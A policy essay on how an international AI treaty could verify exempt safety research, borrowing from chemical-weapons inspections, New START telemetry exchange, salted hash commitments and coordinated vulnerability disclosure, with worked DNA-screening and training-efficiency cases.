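Arms control offers two precedents for showing a rival something sensitive without publishing it. One is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which bans chemical weapons but lets members make small amounts of the most dangerous agents to develop protection against them. This is close to an exemption for safety research. Each member may hold no more than a tonne of these agents for all permitted purposes. It must declare where it makes them, admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and report to the OPCW each year on its protective programme.

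The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex lets a country decide whether the information it supplies is confidential. OPCW staff see confidential information only if their work requires it, and they sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. A special commission handles disputes between a member and the organisation over leaks.

A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection at short notice. Under the treaty's "managed access" rules, the host may then remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed substance is present. It can also ask the inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of visiting all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden does not break the treaty.

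An AI agreement could borrow most of this, but chemical inspectors have the advantage of a list of banned substances. They can use a machine to test whether any are present without learning anything else about a factory. Nobody could write a similar list of dangerous training methods, since the worst ones may not exist yet. Challenge inspections, the strongest form of inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, are also unproven, because no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

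The other precedent involved an actual delay. When a country tests a long-range missile, the missile's sensors send back flight measurements called telemetry. Scher and colleagues note that the START I treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to share almost all of this data, along with any equipment needed to play it back.

New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, required much less. Once a year, the two countries exchanged telemetry from an equal number of the previous year's launches, up to five each. Each country chose which of its own launches to share, and neither had to publish anything. The equal numbers reassured both countries that they would not give away more than they received, but each could hold back its most revealing tests. That was tolerable because the treaty limited launchers and warheads, which both sides could count without telemetry.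 AI inspectors might have no such alternative evidence.

The exchange ended in 2023, after Russia suspended its participation, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An AI agreement could break down the same way, and a party that had read the others' findings would keep what it had learned.

### Sealing a record with a hash commitment

A delay gives a laboratory time to rewrite its records before anyone inspects them. A hash commitment prevents this without revealing the record. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short code. The steps are as follows:

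1. The laboratory writes its record, m.
2. It chooses a long random number, called a salt.
3. It computes c = H(m, salt), where H is the hash function, and gives c to the other parties.
4. It keeps m and the salt secret.
5. When the time comes, it hands both to an inspector, who repeats the computation and compares the result with c.

If the laboratory had changed even a comma, the inspector would get a different code. The method is secure as long as nobody can find two texts that produce the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for good modern hash functions.

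The salt stops people from guessing the text. Without it, if a record contained only the number of successful attacks out of ten, a rival could compute the codes for all 11 possible answers and find the match. With a long salt, the rival would also have to guess the random number, which is practically impossible.

Anthropic already does something similar for software flaws. On 2 November 2026 its public ledger had 7,349 entries, each computed with the hash function SHA-3-512, which produces a code of 128 characters. It reveals more about each flaw in stages:

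| Stage | What the public sees |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The code and the date of the commitment |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| When the disclosure period ends | Also the flaw's identifier, the project and the type of flaw |

If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the code and date stay in the ledger with a note that it was withdrawn. This helps stop a dishonest laboratory from sealing two contradictory records of the same experiment and later revealing only the one that suits it, because inspectors could demand to see the other record too.

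The dates in the ledger are less reliable, because they come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the company computed or posted the code. Parties to a treaty could avoid this problem by sending each other the codes on the day they seal a record, so each recipient would have its own proof of the date.

A commitment proves that a text has not changed, but the text may have been wrong from the start. Some of the findings in Anthropic's ledger may be false alarms, for example, and sealing them does not correct the errors.

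The set of records may also be incomplete. At least four-fifths of the candidate flaws that Claude models had found by November had no entry in the ledger, because Anthropic lists only flaws it has reported or plans to report. But a government could deliberately hide a project by not sealing a record of it.

A matching code also does not prove that the treaty allowed the work. A laboratory could seal an accurate account of a forbidden experiment, so an inspector would still have to read enough of the account to recognise the violation.

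Commitments are still useful when inspectors choose records at random. Suppose a party seals 50 records, five of them false, and inspectors then open ten. They have about a 69% chance of picking at least one false record. The party can't correct the false records after learning which ten were chosen, because the other parties already hold the codes. Inspectors would still have to recognize that a record is false, perhaps by comparing it with the laboratory's computer logs.

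### One protocol and two findings

The illustrative protocol below combines these elements with CVD practice. No government has proposed it, and its numbers are invented.

| Day | Step | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The laboratory seals its record | The treaty body and the other parties receive only the codes |
| 1 to 180 | Defenders work on mitigation | Those who can reduce the harm get the details they need |
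| By 7 | The treaty body publishes a notice | Everyone learns the broad subject, the date and the deadline |
| By 30 | Inspectors visit under managed access | A small team checks that the work was permitted |
| 180 | The laboratory publishes, unless the parties grant one extension of up to 180 days | Everyone |

The laboratory would seal the record in three separate parts, each with its own salt. The first would state that the danger exists, the second how serious it is, and the third how to produce it. The laboratory could then open the first two parts and leave the third sealed. If a single code covered the whole record, nobody could check any part without seeing all of it.

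Mitigation begins on day 1, before the inspectors arrive, because a treaty should not create another reason to delay it. In the botulinum case, the people who could test a treatment waited more than two years for a sample.

The first test case is a gap in DNA screening, much like the one Microsoft's researchers found in 2023. The laboratory discovers that AI design tools can disguise toxin genes and seals its record. Google Project Zero's early notices name the vendor and product, but mentioning DNA screening here would show attackers where to look, so the laboratory's notice should mention only a weakness in a biological safeguard.

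The inspectors need to know that the laboratory used an existing design tool, trained no large model and made none of the toxins. They can learn this from computer logs, purchase records and a visit to the laboratory. The staff can cover the disguised sequences, as a chemical plant can cover sensitive equipment.

Meanwhile, the companies that make the screening software repair it. If the Microsoft team had followed this protocol from the date of its internal report, day 180 would have fallen in April 2024, while the team was still testing the repairs. With the full extension, publication would have come in October, about three months after the consortium of DNA companies learned how to get the new software. The companies actually had about five months, so the protocol would have given them less time but probably would not have left many of them exposed.

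On day 360 the laboratory discloses that the gap exists and publishes the share of disguised genes that the software missed, along with a general account of the method. A custodian keeps the sequences, as IBBIS does now. Because the laboratory sealed them separately, the custodian can later prove to a vetted reader that they are the originals. Governments can check the repair for themselves by placing trial orders. The protocol works well here because every party is exposed to the danger and gains from the same repair.

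The protocol works much less well for a training method that needs less computing. Suppose a laboratory trying to make models more honest discovers how to train them with a tenth of the usual computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability threefold each year, so this discovery would equal about two years of ordinary progress.

Their draft allows groups of chips to operate outside monitored facilities if their combined computing power does not exceed that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At half its rated speed, such a group would need about four years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the largest the draft allows. With the new method, it could produce an equally capable model in about five months. Publishing the method would therefore let many small groups secretly train such models, which the draft was meant to make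 impractical.

Nobody can patch a more efficient training method, and each step of the disclosure protocol creates a problem. A notice that mentions training efficiency would prompt other laboratories to look for the method. Inspectors would probably have to understand the method to judge whether the work was permitted, and they would still know it afterwards. On day 180, the rule would require publication even though the delay had made nobody safer.

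The parties could respond by lowering their limits tenfold. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to approve the change. But with limits that low, nobody could run more than one or two chips without monitoring, and inspectors would have to visit many harmless research groups.

To set the new limit, officials need to know that the method reduces the computing needed tenfold, but not how it works. Inspectors could confirm the reduction without reading the code if the laboratory trained a small model in a monitored facility, where they could measure the computing used and test the model. This would also guard against a party exaggerating a discovery to force stricter limits on its rivals. But the test might not show whether the reduction would be as large for bigger models.

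The protocol therefore needs an exception for findings of this kind. By day 30, the laboratory should have to name the people who will be better protected at the deadline. If it can't, the first two parts of the record should still be published on the usual timetable, but the method should stay secret, with the secrecy openly acknowledged and reviewed by the parties every year. Any government that wanted to avoid publication would be tempted to use this exception, but limiting it to the method would at least stop a party from using it to hide that a danger exists.

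### When a party is the attacker

A treaty party may well want to break into another party's computers, whereas a software vendor rarely wants to break into its customers'. During the delay, the government whose laboratory made the discovery could use it while appearing to follow the rules. China already collects unpatched flaws, and the United States has a process for deciding which ones to keep for its own use.

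The best reply is that this government could use the discovery anyway, and without a treaty it could keep the secret for as long as it liked. Under the protocol, a coordinator would warn defenders in every country on day 1, so the government would soon be attacking systems that their owners were repairing. This reply is good for the DNA gap, because the repair removes most of the method's value, but it does not apply to the training method, which stays useful however long the others prepare.

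Warning defenders creates a risk because some of them, such as vendors covered by China's 48-hour rule, have to tell their governments. A coordinator can reduce that risk by sending such vendors only what they need to write a fix, without a working exploit, though a capable agency may be able to build one from the description.

### Extensions without end

Project Zero could be strict about extensions because it decided on them alone. Treaty parties would have to decide together, and the voting rule could matter more than the number of days in the deadline.

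MIRI's draft requires consensus on a council whose only members at first are the United States and China. If publishing a finding needed consensus, either country could keep it secret forever by voting no. If extending the delay needed consensus, either could force publication by voting no, and a country that had already repaired its own systems might do so while the other was still exposed.

A majority vote by technical experts, including some from other countries, would remove both vetoes, but the two countries might not accept it. It would be simpler to fix the maximum delay in the treaty and make publication automatic when the delay ends. The parties could still grant the one extension, but only on evidence that outsiders can check, such as trial orders that still get past the repaired screening software. A fixed limit could occasionally force a publication that everybody regrets. But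 without one, a government could always say that its repairs needed more time, and outsiders could not tell whether that was true.

### What early readers keep

An inspector who works for a rival government may learn enough from a finding to save that government months of research. Secrecy agreements like the OPCW's can keep honest inspectors from sharing what they read, but not inspectors whom an intelligence service sent to collect it.

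New START called for both sides to give away the same amount of information. An equal number of AI inspections would not ensure this, since one side's findings might be more valuable. If each side could choose what to show, as in New START, it would show its least interesting work. Random selection from sealed records would remove that choice, but it could expose a side's most dangerous finding.

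The best protection against leaks is to show inspectors less information. They could measure how much computing a project used, watch a demonstration and question the staff before asking for the method. If they still had to see it, the parties could appoint a few experts from countries with no advanced AI industry and bar them for several years from working for a developer. That would make a leak less likely, although such countries may have few people who understand the newest methods.

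Rivals would still gain some advantage, because even knowing that a discovery was made helps them. A government that can't accept this much exposure will not accept inspections of its exempt research, and it would also have to go without the right to inspect its rivals' research.

### Work that nobody reports

The protocol depends on the laboratory sealing a record, which it may not do. After Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its stockpile, inspectors spent years finding gaps in the declaration.

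A government may also not know what its own companies have found. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, notes that no US federal law requires AI developers to report dangerous capabilities. China's government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share supervision of them, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to models. Smaller firms may not recognise a finding they ought to report. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, found that small and medium-sized companies rarely treated the possible misuse of their technology as a top priority.

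Inspectors can look for missing records by comparing the computing a laboratory has done with the computing its records cover. If the chips at an exempt laboratory carried out 10^23 operations in three months and its sealed records cover only 7 × 10^22, the laboratory has to explain the other 3 × 10^22, which is three times the amount at which MIRI's draft would require approval for a training run. But researchers can work out a new method with a few unmonitored chips, or on paper, without leaving such a gap.

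For that kind of work, inspectors would have to rely on people. Scher and colleagues propose interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and whistleblower programmes. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, which makes this difficult but not absurd. Because the draft calls for penalties for restricted research, researchers would also need a promise that they will not be punished for promptly reporting an accidental discovery. Otherwise, they might be too afraid to report it.

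Sealed records would strengthen a whistleblower's evidence. If someone proves that a project existed in March, and the other parties hold no code for it from that time, the government can't produce a record in June and claim that it dates from March. It would have to explain why the record was missing.
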